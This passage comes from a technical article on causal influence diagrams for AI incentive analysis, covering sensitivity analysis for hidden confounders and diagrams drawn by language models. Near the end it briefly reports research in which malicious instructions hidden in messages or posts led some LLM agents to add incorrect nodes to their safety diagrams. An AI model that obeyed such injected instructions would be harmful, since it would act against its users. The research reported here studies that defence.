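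However, extra arrows can make conclusions less informative. In an experiment in *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026), the true graph limited a causal effect to between 0.01 and 0.41. Two wrongly added arrows widened the range to between −0.35 and 0.67. The wider range still contained the narrower one, but it no longer showed whether the effect was positive. Similarly, a larger diagram with too many arrows will admit almost every incentive, so its conclusions will be true but of little use.

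### Hidden common causes

The arrow from opinion to clicks mattered most in the table of eight diagrams, and it's also the hardest to establish from data. Upsetting news might agitate users and also make them click more. Opinion and clicks would then be correlated even if agitation had no effect on clicks.

An analyst can represent this possibility with a double-headed arrow between two variables, which stands for a hidden common cause. Taeb and colleagues cover such graphs, and some discovery algorithms allow for them. In a CID, the analyst can instead give the hidden cause its own node, with a possible arrow to each of the two variables, and run the two-diagram test as before. The ICI verdicts in the table don't change, because posts have no effect on the news. The news only weakens the correlation as evidence for the arrow.

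Sensitivity analysis can show how much weaker. Cinelli and colleagues recount the classic example. In the 1950s, the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed in 1959 that such a gene would have to be at least nine times as common in smokers as in non-smokers to explain the whole association. Most experts found this implausible.

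Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, developed a general version for regression. In the recommender, let $R^2_O$ be the share of the variation in opinion that a hidden cause explains, after accounting for posts. Let $R^2_U$ be the share of the variation in clicks that it explains, after accounting for posts and opinion. The error that the hidden cause introduces into the estimated effect of opinion on clicks then has the size

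$|\text{bias}| = \dfrac{s_U}{s_O}\sqrt{\dfrac{R^2_U\, R^2_O}{1 - R^2_O}}$

where $s_U$ is the standard deviation of clicks after accounting for posts and opinion, and $s_O$ is that of opinion after accounting for posts.

Their *robustness value* r summarises the result in one number. It is the share of both variations that a hidden cause would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. If opinion explains a share ρ² of the variation in clicks that posts leave unexplained, then

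$\dfrac{r^2}{1-r} = \dfrac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}$

For example, if ρ² is 0.04, r is about 0.18. A hidden cause that explained less than 18% of the remaining variation in both opinion and clicks could not account for the whole association. If it explained all the remaining variation in clicks, it would need to explain only 4% of the remaining variation in opinion to account for the whole association.

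Whether 18% is a lot depends on the setting. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest comparing the hidden cause with an observed variable. If a user's age explained 2% of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome, a hidden cause would have to explain far more than age does. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026), a hidden cause would have needed to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both to reduce an estimate to zero.

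According to *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026), Chernozhukov and colleagues extended the approach beyond linear models in 2022. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) adapts the approach to treatments that whole groups receive together, as when a company changes its recommender one region at a time.

A high robustness value can justify moving an arrow from "possible" to "certain", but not excluding one, because a hidden cause can also mask a real effect. For the recommender, suppose the analyst becomes confident that opinion affects clicks, and the company then shows posts at random and finds that they change opinions. The experiment doesn't show whether posts do this directly or through time on the site, but the analyst doesn't need to know, because every remaining diagram admits an ICI on opinion.

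This kind of sensitivity analysis helps most with claims about ICIs and VoC, which depend on a variable's effect on utility. It can also support the claim that there is an RI, by showing that a hidden cause is unlikely to explain the association between a sensitive attribute and something the agent observes. Claims about VoI don't require it if the data come from randomised decisions, because an observation can be useful whether or not it affects utility.

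Measuring the strength of an ICI takes more work because an ICI is an indirect effect. *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) extends Cinelli and Hazlett's method to indirect effects. Cinelli and colleagues warn that estimating these effects also requires an assumption about how outcomes under different treatments are related, and that no experiment can enforce or refute this assumption. Anyone who uses a SCIM has already made such an assumption by treating the noise variables as independent.

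### Diagrams drawn by language models

When a language model draws the diagram, there may be no expert who can say which arrows are certain. The agents in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* draw their own CIDs and use a function that checks for cycles, disconnected parts and other structural faults, but it can't check whether an arrow is correct.

The choice of diagram can have a large effect on what agents do. On a set of risky tasks on a simulated phone, agents based on GPT-4o refused 80.0% of the tasks when they revised their diagrams along the way, but only 37.1% when they kept their first diagram. In one task, a user asked the agent to follow a friend's suggestion in a text message, and the friend turned out to be planning a theft with the user. Only the revised diagram included the theft. On a set of harmful coding tasks, where the danger was usually visible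 from the start, revision made almost no difference to the refusal rate (46.9% against 46.4%).

Revision can also make a diagram worse. Some tasks contained malicious instructions hidden in messages or posts, and agents based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes responded by adding incorrect nodes to their diagrams. The Gemini agents resisted one of the ten attacks and the Qwen agents resisted three, while agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted all ten.

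Language models can also draw too many arrows. In *Causal DAG Summarization (Full Version)* (2025), GPT-4 produced a causal graph with 33 arrows that were not in the original, which had only 23. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones presumably draw better diagrams. But a user who sees only one diagram still can't tell which of its arrows the model would draw again.

An analyst can start by comparing several drawings, putting arrows that appear in every drawing in the smaller diagram and arrows that appear in at least one in the larger diagram. The comparison is not very informative unless the drawings are reasonably independent. Hahm and colleagues, who developed Causal Influence Prompting, generated their diagrams at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Repeating a request at that setting would mostly return the same diagram, so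 it is better to vary the wording, the temperature and the model. Someone also has to match the nodes across drawings, since one drawing's "engagement" may be another's "time on site". Every model may still omit the same arrow, so an arrow's absence from all the drawings isn't enough to exclude it.

Taking a majority vote on each arrow is a poor substitute for this comparison. Suppose one drawing has posts → opinion, a second has opinion → clicks, and a third has both. Each arrow appears in two of the three drawings, so the majority diagram has both and admits an ICI on opinion, even though only the third drawing admits one. The two-diagram test would return "no" for the smaller diagram and "yes" for the larger, so the analyst would know to investigate those two arrows.
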